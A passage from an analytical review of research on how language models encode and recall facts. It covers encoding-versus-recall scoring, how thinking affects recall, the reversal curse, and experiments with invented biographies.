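The Wikipedia text before the gap is typically about 100 words long and does not contain the answer. Since developers very probably train on Wikipedia, the completion task closely resembles what the model did in training.

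Each model answered every question eight times. The grade *g* of a question is the share of right answers among those that another model could mark as right or wrong. A fact counts as encoded if at least one of the two encoding questions *E* has a grade above 0.5, and as known only if all four bare questions *Q* do:

$$\text{encoded:}\ \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known:}\ \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5$$

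The models answered the bare questions both with and without thinking, the text a model generates before its final answer. They answered the encoding questions only without thinking, so that they could not work out an answer they had not stored.

### What the models encoded and recalled

The table shows seven of the 13 models. The last column, which divides the second by the first, gives the share of encoded facts that a model knew without thinking.

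| Model | Encoded (%) | Known without thinking (%) | Known only with thinking (%) | Encoded but never known (%) | Known without thinking, share of encoded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
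| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro passed the encoding test on 26% of the facts but failed to recall them, and GPT-5 did the same on 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%, still far more than the 1.6% and 4.0% of facts that the two models neither encoded nor knew.

Larger Gemma 3 models encode more facts and recall a larger share of what they encode. Among encoded facts, the share known without thinking rose from 6% to 47% with size. Calderon and colleagues also conclude from these models that greater size does not necessarily improve access to what a model stores, because the share of all facts that are encoded but not recalled grows with size. But that share had to be small in the smallest Gemma, which encodes very few facts.

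### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The definition of knowing a fact is deliberately stricter than the definition of storing it. The researchers argue that one success in a helpful context is enough to show that a fact is stored, while a model that really knows the fact should still get it right when the wording or direction changes. Each definition is reasonable by itself, but the difference between the two percentages mixes the effect of the context with the effect of requiring one success out of two for storage and four out of four for knowledge.

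To see how large the second effect could be, suppose that the context makes no difference and a model passes every question with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1-(1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{known}) = p^4$$

When *p* is 0.93, the model encodes 99.5% of facts and knows 75%. It seems to lose a quarter of the facts it encodes, about the same share as Gemini-3-Pro, even though it answers bare questions exactly as well as it completes Wikipedia articles.

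Real questions about the same fact are not independent, and grading by the majority of eight answers removes much of the random variation. If all six questions about a fact always succeeded or failed together, the uneven count would create no gap. The truth lies somewhere between, and the published figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate. Among encoded facts, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%. Subtraction gives the rest:

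| GPT-5 without thinking | Share of encoded facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Passes in both directions | 65 |
| Passes direct, fails reverse | 18 |
| Passes reverse, fails direct | 9 |
| Fails in both directions | 8 |

So GPT-5 correctly answered both questions in one direction for more than three-quarters of the encoded facts that it supposedly could not recall without thinking. Only the direct questions ask for the same answer as the encoding tasks, so the 17% that it failed there is a better estimate of what a model loses without the Wikipedia text. This comparison is still uneven, because the model must answer both wordings of the direct question but pass only one of the two encoding tasks. Comparing success rates on just the contextual question and the direct question, which differ in little except the text in front, would remove the imbalance.

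Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds, up to 0.99, and still found that the strongest models encoded nearly everything and often failed to recall it. This result answers the objection that 0.5 is arbitrary, but the uneven count is the same at every threshold.

Differences in wording may account for some of the failures, although the researchers report that phrasing is not a factor. They ran 104 significance tests comparing the two wordings of each type of question for every model, with and without thinking, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. But such a test can only detect whether one wording is better overall. Suppose each wording succeeds on 1,720 of the 2,150 facts, but 200 facts pass only with the first and another 200 only with the second. Both wordings score 80%, yet the result depends on the wording for 400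 facts, nearly a fifth of the total, and all 400 count as unknown. Faghih and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4.1's answers to SimpleQA.

### What the original context contributes

Passing an encoding task shows that a model has stored a fact only if the model could not have worked it out from the text. The instructions for selecting facts excluded obvious cases, such as the country that follows "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". But they also called for texts that strongly suggest a single answer, and the stronger the suggestion, the less a model needs to have stored. One example labeled excellent in the instructions is "tennis player" for Liam Broady, where the preceding text describes him as a British professional. A model with no information about Broady could get this right by guessing from a short list of sports.

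Few of the texts can reveal the answer to every model, because the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, passed the encoding test for only 14.3% of the facts and had presumably learned some of those. A stronger model may still infer the answer by combining the clues with other things it has learned. This is more likely to work for professions and countries than for names like Bobby Paterson. Putting an invented subject into the text, the control described earlier for added sentences, would show how often this happens.

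A word-for-word continuation doesn't prove that the passage was in the model's training data either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists examples. Some follow a pattern, as when a model continues a calendar after "Saturday, December 20 Sunday". Others are lists of facts, such as US presidents and their terms of office. The model has probably learned these facts from other texts, so completing the list is still good evidence that it encodes them.

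These doubts lower the figure of 95–98% by an unknown amount. They would overturn the basic finding only if GPT-5 were inferring the answers to most of the direct questions it failed, and the selection rules make that unlikely for names, dates and exact numbers.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model's recall of a fact depends on the conditions in which it learned that fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) notes a parallel in human memory, where recall depends on how the test relates to the way a person learned the material. If the same holds for models, recall should be worst when a question differs from the training text, or when the training text contained few versions of the fact.

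The researchers compared the 20% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages (rare facts) with the 20% from the most visited (popular facts). Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Without thinking, it knew 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The researchers take this to mean that the model has stored most rare facts but has trouble recalling them.

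The uneven scoring could also produce this pattern. Suppose a model passes each question with a probability of 0.93 for popular facts and 0.77 for rare ones, whatever the context. By the formulas above, it would encode 99.5% of popular facts and 94.7% of rare ones, a gap of about five points, but know 75% and 35%, a gap of 40 points. The encoding test is so lenient that nearly every fact passes, which leaves no room for a large gap, while the knowledge test magnifies any difference. Comparing the two gaps is therefore uninformative, although the high encoding rate for rare facts is informative on its own.

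*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) explains poor recall of rare topics by limited capacity instead. Testing models on scholarly references, it found that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the number of parameters *N* and on how much the training data contain about the topic, *f*:

$$\text{quality} \approx \sigma(\alpha \log N + \beta \log f + \gamma)$$

The curve accounts for 60% of the variation across 16 models. On this view, a model has to compress many facts, some common and some rare, into a fixed number of weights, and it stores the rare ones less precisely. The study measured only recall, though, and a larger model could recall more because it stores more facts or because it retrieves them better. Many scholarly references are also more obscure than the subjects of Wikipedia pages, so capacity may be the main limit on recalling them even if it is not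 on WikiProfile.

Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. This matches earlier experiments, in which models trained on "A is B" often failed when asked about B. When given four options to choose from, nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

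A model can answer the multiple-choice question without having learned the link in both directions. When "Love and Money" appears as an option, the model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction in the Wikipedia text, and find that Paterson matches. The bare question lacks that cue. The model can also eliminate options such as Friends Again, which the question itself rules out. The result therefore supports a narrower claim, that failing a reversed question is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

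### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts for which the model had failed the encoding test. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mostly by letting a model recall what it has stored, and less by letting it derive new answers.

These percentages make the comparison look more secure than it is. Gemini-3-Pro failed the encoding test on only about 40 facts, and those were probably among the hardest in the set. For many encoded facts that didn't count as known, by contrast, the model fell short in only one direction, so thinking had less to correct.

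Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. On a reversed question, a model that thinks can list several bands and check each one in the original direction, which makes the task close to multiple choice.

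In the models trained to think, thinking raised both the chance that at least one of eight answers was right and the chance that nearly all eight were. More varied answers could explain the first increase but not the second. When the researchers prompted the three larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the chance of at least one right answer rose but consistency fell. Prompting a model to reason therefore had a different effect from training it to, although the two groups of models also differ in size and in other parts of their training.

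### Answers within reach of many attempts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues studied why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, three models whose thinking can be switched on and off. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

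They measured results with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. To estimate it, a researcher samples a larger number of answers *n*, counts the right ones *c*, and works out how often a random choice of *k* of them would include a right one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A benchmark's pass@*k* is the average over its questions. If two of 100 answers to a question are right, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. A high pass@*k* shows that the model can produce a right answer, but not that it could tell that answer from the wrong ones.

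Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both sets of questions, often more at high *k*. Some pass@*k* scores nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. These gains are the basis for the claim that thinking brings out answers the models could not otherwise reach.

Thinking raised both pass@1 and pass@100. A wider range of guesses could explain the rise in pass@100, because lucky guesses inflate pass@*k* just as they inflate the share of questions answered correctly with at least one wording, but it would not explain the rise in pass@1. Thinking probably did not produce these gains by breaking complex questions into steps, since about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. It also showed no greater benefit on the more complex questions, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

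### Meaningless filler and recalled facts

To separate the effect of the thinking's content from that of its length, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer after it. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were right. The last three rows leave out 25 SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions questions, so they are not exactly comparable with the first two.

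| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler as long as the original thinking | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only thinking that states facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only thinking in which all stated facts are correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Gekhman and colleagues also tested a control in which they wrote "Let me think." only once, because the model might work better in thinking mode regardless of filler length, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. This helped consistently less than the long filler, so length also mattered. They attribute this to the extra computation a network performs for each token it processes. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000.

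For single answers, filler achieved about three-quarters of the gain from real thinking on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine-tenths on EntityQuestions. This weakens the view that thinking helps mainly by supplying cues, since "Let me think." contains none. But it fits the critics' broader argument, because the filler adds no information and the model still gives correct answers that it had missed without it.

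Over many attempts, filler did much worse than real thinking, so the researchers also tested what the thinking contained. They listed the facts the model had written while thinking, then removed any that only repeated the question or gave away either the right answer or the one the model had chosen. They then turned thinking off and gave the model the question and the remaining facts. For comparison, they gave it meaningless text of similar length.

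The recalled facts raised pass@*k* considerably more than the meaningless text and recovered most of the benefit of thinking. When the researchers put the facts where the thinking normally goes, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full thinking. The main filter kept statements that mention the answer in another context. A stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, which reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still clearly helped more than the meaningless text.

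The researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the statements from that list, except the one about the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

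The nine kings are a cue in the strict sense, because they do not include Birendra's name and the model's own weights supplied them. But they also change the question, since after a list that ends with the ninth king, the model only has to recall who came next and no longer has to count. It may never have stored "Birendra was the tenth king" as a separate fact. The experiment shows that the model had enough information to answer, although its failure on the direct question had suggested otherwise, but it does not show in what form the model stored that information.

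In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce such cues. One model writes linking facts and adds them to an incomplete set of retrieved ones, and an unchanged copy then answers from the enlarged set. The first model gets a reward if the copy's answer is right. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.7% to 40.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and from 51.6% to 54.0% on TriviaQA. They estimate that more than half of the added facts had not come out under direct prompting. They removed the right answer from the retrieved facts but not from the added ones, so some of the gain may come from the first model writing down the answer for the copy.

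### When a recalled fact is wrong

The facts a model writes for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had another model check each recalled fact by searching the web. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the recalled facts were correct, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%.

Much of this difference must come from the questions, because an obscure subject makes both false facts and wrong answers more likely. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted accuracy after a false fact against accuracy after only correct facts and fitted a line, with a slope of 0.86 on EntityQuestions and 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified. If the line passes near the origin, a model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time after only correct facts would do so about 60%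 of the time after a false one, a gap of about ten points compared with 39 in the raw figures.

Even within one question, the false fact may not be the cause of a wrong answer. An unsure model may write more before it answers, and a longer list of facts is more likely to contain an error. The same limitation applies to the bottom rows of the table above, which show how accurate the model would be if someone could keep only the attempts with correct facts. Picking out those attempts requires a web search, which could usually find the answer directly.

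### Training models to recall

Current reasoning models learned to think largely on mathematics and programming. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether these models also think well when recalling facts. Preventing three open models from thinking lowered their scores on two sets of factual questions by 6.9 points on average. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt, which ought to be unnecessary for models that already think, raised recall by 0.8 points on average across four models. The same addition slightly lowered the mathematics scores of three of the four. So the models were not using thinking for recall as well as they could, but prompting could improve it only slightly.

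Training helped more. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for answering TriviaQA questions correctly. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. They saw no evidence that the thinking itself had improved, and often the trained model wrote the right answer earlier.

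Such training also works without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer immediately, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. The untrained models could usually produce the newly recalled answers within 256 attempts, so Yang and colleagues argue that training mainly made the models more likely to give answers they already had.

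Their breakdown by question supports this. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions where the usual answer was wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none. Some of the gain on Natural Questions may come from learning what kind of answer its questions require, but models trained on one set of questions also improved on others. SimpleQA was again the exception, and Llama's score there fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. SimpleQA's questions are hard enough that these small models may lack most of the facts.

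Training can also damage recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after training on questions from a single field, a model's TriviaQA score fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its multiple-choice scores on MedMCQA and MMLU held steady or rose slightly. This suggests that the model had kept facts it no longer produced, but the comparison is indirect because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA.

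### Giving the first token of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the smallest cue of all, the first token of the right answer, and let them write the rest. The first sound of a word can similarly help a person who has it on the tip of their tongue. Across 16 open models, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of more than one token.

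The first token also carries information. A model given "P" as the start of the host city of the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris without having learned where the games took place. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and that the model considered about equally likely. They did this only for questions where the right first token was not among the model's likely candidates.

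Either token usually changed the answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence of knowledge. But the four models tested continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. If we correct for guessing, as we did earlier for the drug questions in *CLADE*, the models had some relevant knowledge in roughly a fifth to a third of these cases. They might not have known the fact itself, since a general idea of which names suit a question could also make them continue one start more confidently than the other.

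Recognising the right start did not enable the models to find it. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 first characters for each question and choose among the resulting answers using its own scores. At least one answer was right for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually continued its original wrong start with more confidence than the right one. The search helped only about as much as beam search, a standard way of looking for more probable answers.

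## Facts planted during training

Outside researchers rarely know which texts a public model was trained on. If the model answers a question correctly, the same question may have been in its training data, and if it answers wrongly, the fact may have been missing. Some researchers remove this doubt by inventing facts, training a model on them and testing it. Their experiments show that a model can memorise a fact in a form that questions about it do not bring out, even after extensive training in answering such questions.

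### Biographies that a model can only recite

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program picked each fact at random, except the work city, which was determined by the employer. It then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, always with the facts in the same order. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later names her employer, Meta Platforms, in a sentence that refers to her only as "she".

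1. Train a small left-to-right model from scratch on the biographies until it has memorised them.
2. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
3. Ask the same questions about the other half.

Because the facts are random, nothing in the second step reveals where the other half work. The model can therefore answer correctly in the third step only by guessing or by recalling the fact from a biography.

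The model memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of more than 99% of the facts in them. But on questions about the second half of the people, its average accuracy was only 9.7%. It got 33% of birth dates right, which accounts for more than half of that average. Always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of the work cities right. A 682-million-parameter model trained on 1,350 passes over the biographies also failed, whatever fine-tuning settings the researchers tried.

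The results changed when the training text contained several versions of each biography:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in a fixed order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled each time | 70 |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6 |

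Repetition alone can't explain the improvement, since more than a thousand passes over a single version had not helped.

### Where the model stores an employer

To find out what the rewording changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained hidden-state classifiers to predict each fact at six points in a biography. In the model that had seen one version of each biography, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model that had seen five reworded and shuffled versions, accuracy was nearly 100% from the first point, before the text had stated any of the six facts. The classifier is unlikely to have learned the task itself, because the same kind of classifier failed at the earlier points in the first model.

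The fixed order explains the difference. A left-to-right model can memorise such a biography by learning

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

but a question about the employer supplies only the name, so answering it requires

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$$

A model trained on a single fixed biography never has to predict the employer from the name alone. A model trained on shuffled versions does, because the employer sometimes comes straight after the name. The birth date always comes first in the fixed order, which is probably why the model could answer some questions about it.

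The model still encodes the employer, since it produces the name when given the opening of the biography. Critics of word-prediction probes are therefore right that a wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance. They usually blame the prompt, but a better question would not have helped here. Fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people elicits knowledge far more strongly than rewording does, and it failed because of how the model had stored the fact. A model could in principle get around this by reciting the biography as far as the employer before answering, which would be a simple form of thinking, but these models had to answer at once.

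How a model stores one person's facts also depends on the rest of its training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the training from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. General text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. Real training data describe many people in varied ways, so a large public model is less likely to store facts as badly as the model in the first experiment did.

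A masked model similar to BERT answered questions about birth dates and majors well but mostly failed on the other facts, even after training on varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that such a model learns to predict a hidden word from the most closely related visible one, so it can restore "Bellevue" from "WA" without connecting either to the person. LAMA accepts only one-token answers, which this problem affects least, so BERT's LAMA scores may not show how well it recalls longer ones.

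### Facts learned in one direction

Varied wording does not help if every version states a fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people. For 30 people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third group appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements are reversible. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model (175 billion parameters) on new wordings.

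| Order in training | Questions in the same order (%) | Questions in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a model has to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than giving a name.

The answer probabilities did not reveal any hidden success. Given a description, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. In 11 of 12 runs, across four model sizes, the right name was even slightly less probable on average, though no single difference was statistically significant. The comparison with random names may be a little unfair. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and had it choose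 among four names. It scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names that had come last in training. If some of the random names in the GPT-3 comparison had also come last, the same bias could have hidden a small effect.

By the rules of probability, the two directions are linked:

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})\,P(\text{name})}{P(\text{description})}$$

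If the other two terms stay the same, raising one conditional probability must raise the other. But a network computes the two probabilities from different inputs, and a sentence that gives the name first trains the network only to predict the description from the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) discusses a proof for a simplified one-layer model, in which the forward probability approaches one while the reverse probability never exceeds that of a random guess.

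Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a parent in 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities, but given a parent it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

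Later researchers found several ways to prevent the failure, all of which change the training:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.
- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% for GLM, a model with a different training objective, on a test where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.
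- Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the training facts, then added these to the training text. Accuracy rose to nearly the level that the model reached with all the facts in its prompt, which was close to perfect.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such training changes inside a model. On the invented celebrities, BERT-large answered 86.4% of reversed questions after masked training, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0% after a version of it adapted for left-to-right models. Both scores fell to 0% when training never required the model to predict the name. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The researchers infer that the models store the two directions as separate entries,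 though they can't rule out a more complicated link between them.

If a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries, a wrong answer to a reversed question may mean that it lacks one entry, not that it lacks the fact or failed to recall it. Success on one cloze prompt also doesn't show that the model can complete the reverse. A model that completes "Uriah Hawthorne composed ___" may be unable to complete "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is ___". In current models, thinking narrows the gap between the directions considerably, as GPT-5's results on WikiProfile showed.

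### Expressing knowledge or learning it

Before these experiments, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (*Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, 2021) had argued that light fine-tuning teaches a model to express knowledge it already has. They used a collection of everyday knowledge covering 23 relations, such as where to find something or what might hinder an action. They gave each model three examples per relation, 69 in all, and had people judge whether its statements about other things and events were plausible.

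| Model | No examples (%) | Three examples per relation (%) | Full training set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36.6 | 40.1, fine-tuned | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 | 39.9 | 71.7, in the prompt | – |
| T5-11B | – | 75.7, fine-tuned | 86.4 |

Sixty-nine examples cannot teach a model about thousands of things they do not mention. The examples in GPT-3's prompt did not change its weights. The examples also helped GPT-2 XL only a little, and that model presumably has less knowledge to express.

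Da and colleagues found further support in the weights of T5. Fine-tuning changed the attention layers more than the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's stored knowledge, though they acknowledge that a small average change can include important individual changes. When they swapped the phrases describing different relations, so that each phrase no longer matched its relation, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell by half. The model was evidently using what it had learned about those phrases before fine-tuning.

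The harder problem is that a few examples can teach a model what a plausible answer looks like. Judges accepted "PersonX doesn't have time" as something that might stop a person from taking an animal to the vet, but that answer would fit almost any errand. Pairing each answer with a different event, as suggested earlier for top-five lists, would show how much such answers contribute to the score. Training on the full set makes separating expression from learning even harder, so GPT-2 XL's rise to 72.5% could come from new knowledge, better expression of what it already knew, or both.

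Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) were more pessimistic in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*. After controlling for superficial cues, they concluded that models acquire only limited common sense without training on the task, and that neither larger models nor examples in the prompt were enough to reach human performance. Both studies could be right, since a model may know more than tests reveal and still know less than people do.

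The invented biographies distinguish much more clearly between learning a fact and learning to express it. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the people gives the model no information about the other half, so its 96.6% accuracy on that other half after training on varied biographies must come from what it had already stored. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, the same fine-tuning gave 9.7%. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to express a fact, but only if the model has stored it in a usable form.

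### What small artificial worlds leave out

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had between 124 and 682 million parameters, although they report similar results from a follow-up with a billion parameters and 20 million people. Berglund and colleagues used the full-sized GPT-3 but added their facts by fine-tuning. Public models learn most of their facts in their main training.

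Small models may also lack the capacity to store the same facts in two formats. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained a model with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, a number they chose to strain its capacity. When trained on biographies alone, the model could complete 83.8% of the facts in them. When the training also presented the same facts as questions and answers, it could complete only 18.8%, but it answered nearly 100% of the questions correctly. Howe and Wingate suggest that the two formats competed for space because the model stored the facts separately for each. A word-prediction test in biography form would have missed most of what this model could answer. However, the questions had been in its training, and a larger model might have room for both formats.

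Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, used an even smaller setup, with 100 facts and ten artificial sentence patterns. When each fact appeared in too few patterns, the model could fail to recall it in a new pattern, no matter how long training lasted. Weights that would have allowed this recall existed, but training did not produce them. More variety slowed learning at first and helped only with enough training.

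Artificial text is a smaller concern, because Allen-Zhu and Li got similar results with biographies that Llama had written in a more natural style. It matters more that the facts are unrelated. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends using random, unrelated facts because a model cannot derive one from another, so a right answer shows recall and not reasoning. But real facts support each other. When Lampinen and colleagues embedded their facts in a larger structure of categories and properties, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Experiments with isolated facts may therefore exaggerate how often models fail to retrieve real knowledge.

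Real facts also vary greatly in how often they appear. Golovneva and colleagues argue that reversal failures persist even after training on trillions of tokens because many facts are rare. Developers can now rewrite text containing such facts before training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe that generates 100 training examples from each segment of about 58,000 source articles, varying the type and style of the query. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that models learn better when training includes blog posts, questions and answers, and textbook chapters based on the same documents. A model trained this way should be less likely to tie a fact to a single wording.

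### Tracing real facts to the training text

Researchers can also test real facts by choosing a model whose training text is public. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the entire pretraining text of OLMo 2 for the names of people, places and other entities. They compared the most frequent names with names that appear exactly once, and used another model to write four-option questions from the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the score of a linear classifier that uses hidden states to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

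| Parameters (billions) | Frequent names: answers | Frequent names: classifier | Names seen once: answers | Names seen once: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86.5 | 82.3 | 53.6 | 84.3 |
| 13 | 87.7 | 82.8 | 60.9 | 82.2 |
| 32 | 92.2 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 84.3 |

Ye and colleagues conclude from the smallest model's scores of 84% and 54% that it encodes rare facts it fails to express. They also conclude that this gap is smaller in larger models. But the two scores do not measure the same thing. Guessing scores 25% on a question with four options and about 50% on the classifier's task of separating right from wrong, and the classifier may detect an error without containing the right answer. The problem is clearest in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose classifier score is lower for frequent names than for rare ones, although the model correctly answers far more questions about the frequent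 names.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are not directly comparable, so they compare rankings instead. Across 24 combinations of model size, prompt and name frequency, the smallest model's result for rare names ranked ninth by classifier score and 23rd by accuracy. But only about two points separate ninth place from 19th on the classifier, so the classifier ranking is not very informative.

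The experiment with worked examples is better evidence. Five examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy on names seen once from 53.6% to 63.3%. On two sets of questions about events after the model's release, the gains were only 1.8 and 3.7 points. If the examples had only taught the model how to handle multiple-choice questions, they should have helped about as much with new events. The largest model gained nothing on rare names, which fits the idea that it already expressed more of what it had stored.

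The comparison with new events has a weakness, because Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly in an open-ended test. The remaining questions were unusually hard, so examples may have had less chance to help. The count of one appearance is also uncertain, because it comes from exact matches of a name and misses other spellings and passages that describe the entity without naming it.

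## What counts as knowing, and what a failed prompt shows

A model trained on one version of each invented biography could complete a person's biography, employer included, but it usually could not answer a question about where that person worked. Whether it knew the employer depends on what counts as knowing. So does any claim that a test understates a model's knowledge. Researchers use at least three standards, often without stating which:

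- **Some prompt:** a model knows a fact if at least one prompt brings it out.
- **Every fair prompt:** a model knows a fact if it answers correctly whenever the question is clear and not misleading.
- **Decoding:** a model knows a fact if a researcher can extract it from the model's internal activations.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that under LAMA's definition, a model knows a fact if at least one wording of the prompt succeeds. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if at least one prompt succeeded, and as known only if every prompt did. Classifiers that rank answers by a model's hidden states rely on decoding those states.

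### Four hard cases

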